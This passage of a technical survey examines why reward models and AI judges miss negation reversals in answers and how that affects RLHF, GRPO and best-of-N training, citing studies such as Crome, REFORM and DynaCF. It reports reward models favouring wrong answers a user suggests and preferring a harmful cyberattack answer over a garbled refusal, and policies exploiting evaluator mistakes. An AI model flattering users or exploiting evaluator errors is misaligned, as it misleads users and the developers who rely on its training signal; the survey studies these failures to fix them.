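The wording of a denial seems to matter. In informal experiments, gabeorosan found that plainly stating that a document was false had little effect on models' belief in it. Attributing the claim to a known fiction author, or having a credible expert deny it, reduced belief significantly. These may work better because they are closer to how people normally dispute claims in writing.

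Negation neglect does not imply that a reward model will come to favour answers marked as worse. The Bradley–Terry loss uses the label to determine which score goes up and which goes down, rather than presenting it as text, so a false answer in the rejected position loses score at every step. Negation neglect also does not imply that a judge will ignore a "not" in a text it is grading, because reading a prompt and learning from a document are different processes.

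If a language model learned a false claim in earlier training from articles that debunked it, a reward model built on it starts with the same error and may score a correct denial below the claim. Preference training would correct this only if it covered the subject. Fine-tuning a judge on written critiques creates the same risk more directly, because critiques quote the errors they describe.

### Four explanations for a missed reversal

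When a reward model gives a reversed answer the same score as the original, several things could have gone wrong. Let $h^+$ be the model's internal state at the end of the compliant answer, $h^-$ its state at the end of the reversed answer, and $w$ the weights of the final scoring layer. The margin is

$$m = w \cdot (h^+ - h^-).$$

It is zero if the two states are the same or differ only in ways the scoring layer gives no weight to.

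**The state does not represent the reversal.** The model's state may no longer contain the "not" by the end of the answer, or the model may never have computed how the "not" changed the claim. If the state recorded only whether a sentence contains "not" and whether it mentions fish or mammals, a linear scoring layer would change the score by the same amount for every "not". It could then get at most one of the two pairs about whales right, like an evaluator that only penalises the word. The layers before the score have to combine the negation with the fact, much as Llama combined "not" and "gas" into "solid".

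To test this explanation, a researcher could freeze a reward model and train a classifier to tell compliant answers from reversed ones by their final states. The test answers should be about new subjects, and "not" should be equally common in both groups. A classifier that did no better than chance would suggest that the information is missing, or at least not in a form that a linear scoring layer could use.

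The scoring layer may not use the model's internal information about the reversal. The classifier might then detect the reversal even though the reward model's scores hardly differ. If so, retraining only the scoring layer on reversed pairs, with everything else frozen, would raise pair accuracy on new subjects. The negation studies make this explanation plausible because they found internal reactions much stronger than the models' answers suggested, although the outputs they measured were words rather than reward scores.

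**The training pairs seldom depended on one word.** If length and polish were enough to separate most pairs, the scoring layer or the layers below it might never have learned to respond to a "not". Counting near-identical pairs in a preference dataset would show how rare they are. A stronger test would train two reward models from the same starting point on equal amounts of data, with edited pairs in only one of the training sets.

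**Style outweighs the reversal.** A reward model may lower an answer's score for the reversed claim but raise it more for a better layout, as many did on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench. This can't explain a miss on a true minimal pair, where both answers have the same style. A test can measure the score margin first with matching styles and then with the more elaborate style on the reversed answer. If the model passes only the first comparison, the reversal lowered the score, but by less than the style raised it.

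An AI judge has no separate scoring layer, but a researcher could run a similar test by having it state what the answer advises before grading it. If the judge states that the answer recommends taking sildenafil with nitroglycerin and still gives it a high grade, it processed the sentence correctly and failed at a later stage. The cause could be missing medical knowledge or, with a yes-or-no question, a bias toward "yes" or "no".

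### Corrections inside reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence about the scoring layer. It tested whether a simple correction could remove known biases from five reward models. Two of the five are built on Llama 3.1 8B, and both negation studies also used versions of that model.

To find the direction of a bias, they took two sets of answers that differed in one feature, such as length, and subtracted the average final state of one set from that of the other. Scaling the result to length 1 gives a direction $p$. They then removed that component from every state before the model calculated its score:

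$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

The correction worked well for a bias against uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one on only 46.3% of questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, before the correction and on 73.0% after it. The correction barely changed the same model's accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was 89.4% before and 89.3% after.

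This supports the fourth explanation, at least for hedging. The reward model had information about which answer was correct, but a few words of doubt often outweighed it. The hedge also contains the word "not", and the experiment can't show whether that word caused part of the penalty.

An older reward model preferred wordy answers, but the four newer ones were biased toward concise ones. AllenAI's model chose a correct mathematics solution over a wrong one in 81.2% of cases when the correct one was concise, but in only 56.2% when it was wordy. The correction raised the second figure to 75.5% and left the first almost unchanged. Developers had apparently trained the newer models to penalize padding too heavily.

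Other biases were harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement also removed useful behaviour. On one set of questions, the rate at which AllenAI's model favoured wrong suggestions fell only from 55.4% to 52.4%, while the share of its own errors that a correct suggestion fixed fell from 78.0% to 19.6%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with information the model needs. A tendency to favour the writing style of particular language models was also hard to remove, though that effect was weak on average.

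They did not test negation, and their correction could repair only some missed reversals. Because the score is linear in the final state, removing $p$ from the state is the same as changing the weights:

$$w \cdot h' = \big(w - (w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h.$$

The correction can therefore remove a penalty for "not" or a bonus for tidy formatting that hides a reversal. It cannot add weight where the scoring layer has none, because it changes nothing when $w \cdot p = 0$.

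The same calculation could still help diagnose why a reward model missed a reversal. A researcher could compute $p$ from compliant and reversed answers. Half of the reversals would add "not" and half would remove it, so that the effect of the word would roughly cancel out in the average. If this direction separated compliant from reversed answers on new subjects while $w \cdot p$ stayed close to zero, the scoring layer would be the part to retrain.

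## Training evaluators on edited pairs

Training experiments can also show why a reward model misses reversals. The most direct test would be the equal-data experiment suggested earlier, in which only one of two otherwise identical reward models trains on edited pairs. If neither model detected reversals on new subjects, the problem might lie deeper in the language model, or the edits might have been poor. Nobody appears to have run this experiment with negated answers. Results from NegBLEURT, a metric trained on negations and paraphrases, suggest that training on edited pairs would help with negation and possibly little else. The closest experiments on reward models use other kinds of edit.

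### Why reversals need neutral edits beside them

Like the test pairs about whales, edited training pairs must include reversals that remove "not" as well as reversals that add it, or a reward model can learn to penalize the word itself. Even with both kinds, the rejected answer is always the edited one, so the model can instead learn to penalize any traces that editing leaves, such as an awkward phrase.

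If a reward model adds $t$ points for a true claim and subtracts $d$ for the word "not" and $e$ for traces of editing, its margins are as follows.

| Edit of a true answer | Margin | Desired margin |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal that adds "not" | $t + d + e$ | Large |
| Reversal that removes "not" | $t - d + e$ | Large |
| Neutral edit | $e$ | Zero |

If the data contain only the first kind of edit, a model with $d = 3$ that ignores whether answers are true has a margin of 3 on every pair and almost no loss. If the data contain both kinds of reversal, a model with $e = 3$ does just as well by rejecting anything that looks edited. Adding neutral edits penalizes that model, provided they leave the same traces as the reversals. But a model that gave every answer the same score would do well on neutral edits alone. Only the combination of both kinds of reversal and neutral edits requires a large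 $t$ with $d$ and $e$ near zero.

### Crome: worse answers, better answers and ties

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines edits that change an answer's quality with neutral pairs. Its method, Crome, starts with about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and expands them using Gemini 2.0 Flash.

1. Gemini reads a question and its two answers, then names five attributes that matter for that question. For a table of two causes of global warming, it chose accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness, in that order of importance.
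2. Gemini rewrites the accepted answer to make one attribute much worse, and the rejected answer to make one attribute much better. Its instructions are to leave everything else alone, and a second prompt checks the result. Each rewrite forms a new pair with its original.
3. To make neutral pairs, the researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie.
4. A reward model trained on the original data screens the new pairs. A pair with a better and a worse answer stays only if this model gives the better one less than an 80% chance of being preferred. A tie stays only if the model favours one side by more than 70 to 30. The final dataset is about 3.5 times as large as the original.

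The new reward model then minimises

$$L = -\sum_{\text{preferences}} \log\sigma(m) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big],$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two scores and $\lambda$ is 1. The second sum is smallest when $m$ is zero, so a preference in either direction adds to the loss.

Pairing the answers with an unrelated question leaves their wording unchanged, so it can't drop a "not" as the paraphrases in reWordBench's regularisation can. It should also discourage a model from penalising "not" regardless of context. If both sildenafil answers appear under a question about boiling eggs, a model that does this still prefers one of them and incurs a loss. However, a model that recognises dangerous advice under any question also incurs a loss.

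The table shows results for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs made by mixing answers from different questions. Its dataset is about as large as Crome's, so comparing the two roughly controls for the amount of data.

| Test | Standard training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RewardBench, average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
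| Chat Hard | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| reWordBench | 61.5% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

A version of Crome that reads both answers together and picks one gained more, from 81.2% to 87.8% on RewardBench and from 60.0% to 72.7% on reWordBench. These gains were about a third smaller when Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, wrote the edits instead of Gemini. Part of the improvement therefore depends on the quality of the edits, or on how well Gemini identifies what makes an answer worse.

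The Chat Hard result matters most for reversals because that set has the subtlest differences. Crome beat standard training by 7 points there, but RRM, which uses no edits of single attributes, scored higher than Crome. RRM also beat Crome with a Qwen model, though Crome did better with a smaller Gemma model. These results are therefore weak evidence that training on degraded answers makes a reward model more sensitive to small changes.

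Crome's edits may be too large to teach reward models to notice small reversals. The prompts specify a "significantly degraded" answer, and the check rejects subtle changes. In the global warming example, the edited answer reverses "a complex issue with multiple causes" to "a simple issue with one major cause". But it also contains several absurdities, such as the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet by making the sky brighter, so a reward model can reject it without noticing the reversal.

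The neutral pairs helped, since models trained only on upgraded and degraded answers did worse on both benchmarks than every version that also had neutral pairs. Crome's training data included none of reWordBench's transformations, so its gain extends to unfamiliar kinds of edit. However, those transformations are all meant to preserve meaning. One of them appends "and false is not true", which adds a "not" without reversing anything in the answer. Srivastava and colleagues did not test reversals by negation.

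### Editing one fact in a caption

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, uses much smaller edits and no human preference labels. Its reward model works with images and text, so it can check each claim against a picture. An accepted caption might describe two brown horses beside a red fence, while the rejected copy changes the fence to blue. A program makes these pairs by substituting words, and it can make 22,000 of them in ten seconds on one processor core.

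Most of the edits change a colour, number, size or position. Some of these replace a word with its antonym, such as "left" for "right", and so come close to reversing the meaning. The other edits join two captions together, shuffle sentences or substitute another image's caption.

The case for editing the same caption rests on what a reward model learns from a pair. With unlimited flexibility and independently drawn answers, training would lead to the score

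$$s^*(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + C,$$

where $p$ is the probability of answer $y$ among accepted answers to prompt $x$, $q$ is its probability among rejected ones, and $\beta$ and $C$ are constants. Any feature that is more common among accepted answers raises the score, whether or not it makes an answer better. If people wrote the accepted captions and a model wrote the rejected ones, the score will partly measure how human a caption sounds.

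The researchers trained a scoring layer on edited pairs. On Multimodal RewardBench, where models wrote both answers, it picked the better answer in 36.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The captions it selected from a pool mentioned objects missing from the picture more often than randomly chosen captions did.

Edited pairs can also tolerate some false originals. In an idealised version of the problem, a share $\eta$ of the originals is correct, every edit turns a correct caption into an incorrect one or the reverse, and the original always carries the "accepted" label. If $\Delta$ is the correct version's score minus the incorrect version's, the average loss is

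$$\eta\log(1+e^{-\Delta}) + (1-\eta)\log(1+e^{\Delta}).$$

The expected loss has slope $\sigma(\Delta) - \eta$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of originals that are correct, so its minimum is at $\Delta = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. When 90% of the originals are correct, the model learns a margin of 2.2 in favour of the truth, and at 60% the margin shrinks to 0.4. The margin changes sign only when most originals are false. This analysis fits negation better than colour changes, because replacing a wrong colour usually produces another wrong colour, whereas negating a false claim makes it true.

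### What a frozen model already knows

In the main experiments, the language model stayed frozen and only a linear scoring layer was trained on the pairs. That layer has 2,048 weights in the smallest model, which has 2 billion parameters. The table compares 15,000 pairs, each containing one edited word, with 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated preference dataset. It excludes the VL-RewardBench questions that overlap with RLAIF-V, as well as two Multimodal RewardBench categories, one of which depends heavily on answer length.

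| Training pairs | Part trained | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One-word edits | Scoring layer | 57.4% | 74.7% |
| RLAIF-V | Scoring layer | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | Whole language model | 61.3% | 72.7% |

This is close to the equal-data experiment, although the edited captions contained more than twice as much text. With the rest of the model frozen, the scoring layer learned more from edited pairs than from ordinary ones. The information it needed must already have been in the model's internal states, which supports the explanation that scoring layers fail to use such information, at least for visible facts.

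The best layer to take those states from was always earlier than the last, and for the 4-billion-parameter model it beat the last layer by 5.8 points. Conventional reward models use the last layer. If the same pattern holds for negation, some of them may be scoring answers after later layers have weakened the effect of "not", as happened with Llama's answers about amphibians.

Adding more errors to the rejected captions barely changed scores on VL-RewardBench, even when every editable word was changed (13.6 on average). Changing every word did raise accuracy on held-out training pairs, from 82.0% to 99.6%. The VL-RewardBench result weakens the suspicion that Crome's edits were too large, though that benchmark doesn't isolate small changes either.

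The kind of edit made more difference. The researchers grouped the edits by how much each one changed the match score from CLIP, a separate model that compares images with text, and trained two scoring layers on different groups. The two layers scored about the same on Multimodal RewardBench (59.7% and 60.3%) but differed on VL-RewardBench's questions about invented details (72.0% and 78.4%). Training data without negations could leave a similar gap that wouldn't show in an average score.

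### Planted errors, harmless edits and natural mistakes

Another test shows how a scorer can pass by detecting edits instead of errors. The researchers planted a single error in each caption, either by substituting words or by using a language model. Every scorer preferred the original at least 93% of the time, apparently including an untrained one that used the language model's probability for the text. When the edit kept the caption true, the untrained scorer still preferred the original 91% of the time. The trained layer on the 2-billion-parameter model chose the original 51.2% of the time, close to chance. The one on the 8-billion-parameter model chose it only 29.1% of the time, so it had learned to prefer harmless edits.

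A reward model also can't learn how much length should count from edited pairs of equal length. On Multimodal RewardBench's safety and bias category, the trained layer scored 99.8% on the smaller model and 18.7% on the larger one, because it favoured short answers in one case and long answers in the other. If a reward model's preference for style outweighs a reversal in meaning, it therefore needs training pairs that differ in style but deserve equal scores.

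Success on planted errors did not carry over to natural ones. When a layer trained on edits chose the best of 16 captions, 39.7% of its choices mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 37.1% of the captions that the policies produced by default (both averaged over two policies and two sets of images). The researchers then trained a layer on 3,462 pairs of the policies' own right and wrong outputs, sorted by automatic checks. With this layer choosing, the rate fell to 32.1%, even though the layer did worse on VL-RewardBench. Some of the planted errors came from a source absent from training, but the researchers did not train or test on negation edits.

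### REFORM: searching for misjudged answers

Both methods require a person or model to choose which features to edit. REFORM uses the reward model's own scores to search for useful examples. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) start with the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because they think these influence the reward model most.

A policy trained to give good answers generates a new answer to each prompt. At each step, a search chooses among the policy's five most probable next tokens, favouring those that lower the reward model's score while keeping the text readable. A second policy, trained on reversed preference labels, generates bad answers while the search raises their scores. The researchers add a new answer to the training data only if the reward model scores a good one below the original pair's rejected answer, or a bad one above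 its preferred answer. They then retrain the reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs.

In one example the search found, the request was for help with a cyberattack. The reward model gave 2.08 to an answer that described ways to carry out the attack and −1.21 to a refusal with garbled spelling and stray capitals. The refusal had the right meaning, but its spelling and capitalization errors put its score more than 3 points below the harmful answer's.

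REFORM needs few new examples. It expanded Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless dataset from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. Accuracy on unedited test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on that dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. With samples of 512, both drops could be due to chance. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on only the new examples reduced accuracy on BeaverTails much further, to 51.5%. An evaluator trained only on reversals might similarly lose accuracy on ordinary preferences.

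On average, the retrained models were more stable when the researchers made good answers wordier, capitalised harmful words, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled them, though they did slightly worse with capitals. These edits were not entirely new, because the search had already produced answers with odd capitals, excess words and misspellings. The tests included no negations. The search could find a reversed answer that scores too well, but only if the second policy tends to write one.

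### DynaCF: giving less weight to fragile preferences

*DynaCF* (2026) uses neutral edits to decide how much each ordinary training pair should count. For pair $i$, let $m_i$ be the accepted answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and $m_{i,k}$ the same difference after the $k$-th of $K$ neutral edits to the accepted answer. The pair's sensitivity and weight are

$$s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m_i - m_{i,k}| + \frac{\mu}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[m_{i,k}<0], \qquad w_i = \max(0.1,\,1-s_i),$$

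where $\mu$ sets an extra penalty for edits that flip the preference. The Bradley–Terry loss for each pair is then multiplied by $w_i$. If a margin of 2.0 falls to 1.6 without headings and to 1.4 after shortening, the average change is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much.

The calculation repeats throughout training because the reward model's weaknesses change. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 69.0% overall on RM-Bench with standard training, 66.4% with weights fixed before training, and 73.1% with weights updated during training. The table gives RM-Bench results by difficulty and for the chat pairs, whose errors are closest to small changes of meaning.

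| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% | 72.1% |

The rough calculation used earlier for RM-Bench separates the effects of correctness and style. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the advantage from correctness rose from 0.57 to 0.67, while the advantage from an elaborate style fell from 0.79 to 0.67. The model therefore became more stable without losing sensitivity, whereas in reWordBench's regularisation experiment, accuracy on the original text fell. Unlike that experiment, DynaCF never trains on the edited answers. Adding a loss on them lowered the average over three benchmarks from 74.9% to between 73.8% and 74.4%.

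DynaCF's edits did not include factual errors like those in RM-Bench, but they closely resembled RM-Bench's differences in length and formatting. Neither the training nor the tests isolated negation.

If reversed answers were added to DynaCF's training data, the method could give less weight to the pairs a reward model most needs to learn from. Suppose the model scores the correct answer in the sildenafil pair only 0.2 above the reversed one, and simplifying the correct answer's wording lowers its score by 0.3. The preference flips, so DynaCF gives the pair less weight. Making the same neutral edit to both answers would keep their styles matched and avoid much of this loss.

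The automatic check on neutral edits would also need to be stricter. For ordinary text, it requires only that an edited answer share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, so an edit that deletes "not" can pass, as it can with reWordBench's filter. DynaCF would then give less weight to a pair that the model had interpreted correctly.

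## What missed reversals do to training and oversight

The harm from a missed reversal depends on how developers use the evaluator's verdict. In training, an evaluator that gives the two sildenafil answers the same score doesn't correct the policy's existing errors, and one that scores the dangerous answer higher makes that answer more common.

### What a policy learns under a KL penalty

The RLHF reward that Stiennon and colleagues used subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. Averaged over the policy's answers, this penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single prompt, training maximises

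$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. The expression in brackets must therefore be the same for every answer, which gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for the compliant answer $y^{+}$ by the one for the reversed answer $y^{-}$ removes $Z$:

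$$\frac{\pi^*(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi^*(y^{-} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{-} \mid x)}\; e^{m/\beta}.$$

The final odds are the starting odds times a factor that depends only on the margin $m$ and $\beta$. Suppose a policy gives only these two answers and initially gives the reversed one 10% of the time, so the starting odds are 9 to 1 in favor of the other answer.

| Margin | Final odds | Reversed answers |
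|---|---:|---:|
| $2\beta$ | 66.5 to 1 | 1.5% |
| $\beta$ | 24.5 to 1 | 3.9% |
| 0 | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| $-\beta$ | 3.3 to 1 | 23% |
| $-2\beta$ | 1.2 to 1 | 45% |

A small margin can have a large effect if $\beta$ is small too. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) set $\beta$ to 0.05 in its main training runs. At that value, a margin of 0.2 would reduce the share of reversed answers from 10% to 0.2%, and a margin of −0.2 would raise it to 86%.

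The formula describes the result of unlimited training, but real training stops much earlier. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that learning is slow when a policy's own answers get similar scores. If $V$ is the average variance of those scores, the time needed to raise the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$. When 10% of answers are reversed and nothing else affects the score, $V = 0.1 \times 0.9 \times m^2$. Halving the margin $m$ cuts the variance to a quarter and raises this minimum time by about 59%.

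An experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy confirmed the effect. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave the answers similar scores. It improved the policy more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59–66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. A separate reward model stood in for human preferences, so "correctly" means in agreement with that model.

A positive margin may also have little effect for a long time if most of the policy's answers start out reversed. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified policy that training can stall on an answer with a mediocre score when that answer starts out much more probable than the best one. In their simulation, the best answer scored 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy came to give the mediocre answer almost every time before it shifted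 to the best one. A reversed answer that scores slightly below the compliant one could stall training in the same way.

AI judges often supply pairwise verdicts instead of scores. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) had policies write two stories per prompt, showed them to a judge in both orders, and discarded the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. The verdicts also cancelled out in most of GPT-4 Turbo's pairwise misses on FBI's negated facts. Under the same rule, those pairs would be excluded from training, so the judge would neither correct nor encourage the reversals.

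### Scores compared within a group

Many developers now train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each score $r_i$ becomes an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean score and $s$ its standard deviation. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage less so. The table shows two groups of eight answers. In both, reversing the advice costs 0.1 points. In the second group, half of the answers also have a tidy layout that earns 1.0 points.

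| Group | Answers | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Same style | 7 compliant | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| Same style | 1 reversed | 1.9 | −2.6 |
| Mixed styles | 3 compliant, tidy | 3.0 | +1.0 |
| Mixed styles | 1 reversed, tidy | 2.9 | +0.8 |
| Mixed styles | 4 compliant, plain | 2.0 | −1.0 |

In the first group, normalisation turns a tiny margin into a strong signal against the reversed answer. A margin of 0.01 would have the same effect, because multiplying every difference in a group by the same number also multiplies the standard deviation by that number. Raychev and colleagues encountered this while training their judges. They gave a bonus for correct verdicts that stayed the same in both orders, but it doubled every nonzero reward in a group, so normalisation cancelled it almost exactly.

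In the second group, the style difference outweighs the margin, so training makes the dangerous answer more probable and the four plain, correct answers less probable. This evaluator would still have a pair accuracy of 100% on minimal pairs. Normalisation also amplifies small errors. If the evaluator scored the reversed answer in the first group 0.01 points too high instead of too low, that answer's advantage would be +2.6.

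If all eight scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Such ties are more likely with yes-or-no verdicts than with finely graded scores. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained policies on science questions with both kinds of judge. One, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote a yes-or-no verdict on each criterion of a rubric. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal state of a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter language model and returns a probability for each criterion. The policy's rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.594 with the yes-or-no judge and to 0.643 with the probe. Fewer ties may have helped, but the probe was also more accurate on a fixed set of answers to science questions.

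### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection uses an evaluator to choose among a policy's answers, without training the policy. Suppose the policy writes four answers, each with an independent 10% chance of being reversed. An evaluator that can't detect reversals picks a reversed answer 10% of the time. One that always detects and rejects them picks a reversed answer only when all four are reversed, with probability $0.1^4$, or 0.01%. An evaluator that always scores reversed answers higher picks one whenever at least one of the four is reversed, which happens 34% of the time.

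Missing some reversals removes most of the benefit of choosing among several answers. If an evaluator rejects half of all reversed answers but can't tell the other half from correct ones, it picks a reversed answer about 5.3% of the time. Generating 100 answers instead of four would not lower that figure, because the reversals it can't recognise would be just as common among the answers it accepts.

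In best-of-N, the size of the margin doesn't matter if nothing else affects the score. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model with perfect rankings is always optimal for best-of-N. Here too, the margin matters once style affects the score. If the margin is 0.1 and a tidy layout is worth 1.0, the evaluator ranks every tidy answer above every untidy one, and correctness only affects the order within each group. If half of the answers are tidy, it picks a reversed one 2.9% of the time, about 290 times as often as a perfect evaluator.

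### From contrasting instructions to chatbots

Shen and colleagues ran the closest experiment linking an evaluator's sensitivity to a trained model's behaviour, but they changed instructions instead of answers. Their benchmark, Contrast Instructions, draws on four datasets: Stack Exchange questions, translations, news summaries and paraphrases of tweets. In each, they looked for pairs of instructions with similar wording but different correct answers, such as what RAM stands for and what ROM stands for. They kept pairs whose sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) had a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9.

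Let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the preferred answers to instructions $I_A$ and $I_B$. The two measures are

$$C_{\text{res}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbf{1}\big[r(I_A,y_A) > r(I_A,y_B)\big], \qquad C_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum \mathbf{1}\big[r(I_A,y_A) > r(I_B,y_A)\big].$$

Response consistency, $C_{\text{res}}$, is measured by changing the answer to a fixed instruction, and instruction consistency, $C_{\text{ins}}$, by changing the instruction for a fixed answer. The table compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model with the majority vote of three of the researchers on 100 examples. The last column shows accuracy on each dataset's ordinary test pairs.

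| Evaluator | $C_{\text{res}}$ | $C_{\text{ins}}$ | Ordinary pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard reward model | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| With ConvexDA and RewardFusion | 57.3% | 54.1% | 75.9% |
| Trained on contrasting instructions | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% | n/a |

The standard model did hardly better than guessing, although it ranked three quarters of ordinary pairs correctly. Its low response consistency is more worrying than its low instruction consistency, because the training loss can explain only the latter. The Bradley–Terry loss compares answers only within a prompt, so nothing in training makes scores comparable between prompts.

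The first remedy, ConvexDA, changes the training data. A program makes five copies of each training example by replacing words with synonyms. It then reduces the copies' embeddings to two dimensions, picks one that lies at a corner of the shape they form, and trains on that copy instead of the original. The second, RewardFusion, changes how the finished model scores an answer. It retrieves training examples $x'$ whose similarity to the new example $x$ is above 0.95 and averages their scores with the new one:

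$$r_{\text{fusion}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{x'} \text{sim}(x,x')\, r(x')}{\sum_{x'} \text{sim}(x,x')},$$

where the sums include $x$ itself. Removing ConvexDA from the combination cost 1.7 points of response consistency, and removing RewardFusion cost 0.8.

Neither remedy seems well suited to reversed answers. ConvexDA's edits are supposed to preserve meaning, so adding them to the training data doesn't train a reward model to detect negation. RewardFusion could even hide a reversal. The two sildenafil answers differ by one word, so its search might retrieve the same neighbours for both and bring their scores closer together.

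In the chatbot experiment, Shen and colleagues trained one chatbot with the standard reward model and another with a reward model fine-tuned on contrasting instructions from Stack Exchange. They used neither remedy. People compared the chatbots' answers to 500 questions, preferring the second chatbot's answer in 42.2% of cases and the first's in 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. They judged 52% of the second chatbot's answers acceptable and 44% of the first's.

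The second chatbot's average rating for usefulness was also higher, 57.8% compared with 50.9%, but factual accuracy barely changed (50.0% compared with 49.1%). Factual accuracy matters most for reversals because reversed advice is a factual error. The answers to two different instructions usually differ in many words, so a reward model could learn to match "cyan" with "subtractive" and still overlook a "not". With only one chatbot for each reward model, some of the difference could also be due to chance in training.

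### Whether benchmark scores predict the trained policy

Shen and colleagues' chatbot improved even though its reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs rose by only one point. Other researchers disagree about how well such accuracy predicts the quality of a trained policy.

Benchmark scores have best predicted reward models' performance in best-of-N selection. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each prompt. A model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices, and the benchmark's factuality questions were the best predictor. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also found a positive correlation with best-of-N performance for their benchmark, *RMB*, and it was stronger than the correlation for the original RewardBench.

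The link between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the policy it trains is weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm for RLHF. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good policies. Some with higher scores produced much worse ones, because they came from a different line of models than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts. Shang and colleagues trained four policies with 13 reward models each, and found that the correlation between the reward models' ranking accuracy and the policies' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

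Other researchers are more optimistic. Liu and colleagues reported a link between RM-Bench scores and policy quality, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores correlate with downstream performance much more strongly than those of other benchmarks, for both best-of-N and PPO. In *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, Frick, Li and colleagues also compared their measures with the results of trained models. However, Lai, Huang and colleagues say in *R-Align* (2026) that those models learned from a fixed set of answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new answers, including ones that exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

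Lai and colleagues compared two judges with almost the same accuracy on RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B (87.9%) and RRM-32B (88.5%). A policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Both judges wrote out their reasons, which Gemini 3 Pro checked against reference explanations. RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 36.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B.

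Across the reward models Lai and colleagues tested, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality was only 0.22 to 0.38. It rose to between 0.92 and 0.96 when a verdict counted as correct only if the reasons were right too. These figures come from only a handful of models, but they suggest that a judge's reasons matter even though training uses only its verdicts. If a judge prefers the correct sildenafil answer because of its bulleted list, the policy learns to write lists.

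Judges that reason before answering don't always train better policies. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reasoned before choosing the better of two stories with judges that chose immediately. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger reference judge on fixed pairs, but the immediate judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one comparison, the policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the policy trained with an immediate judge peaked at 961.

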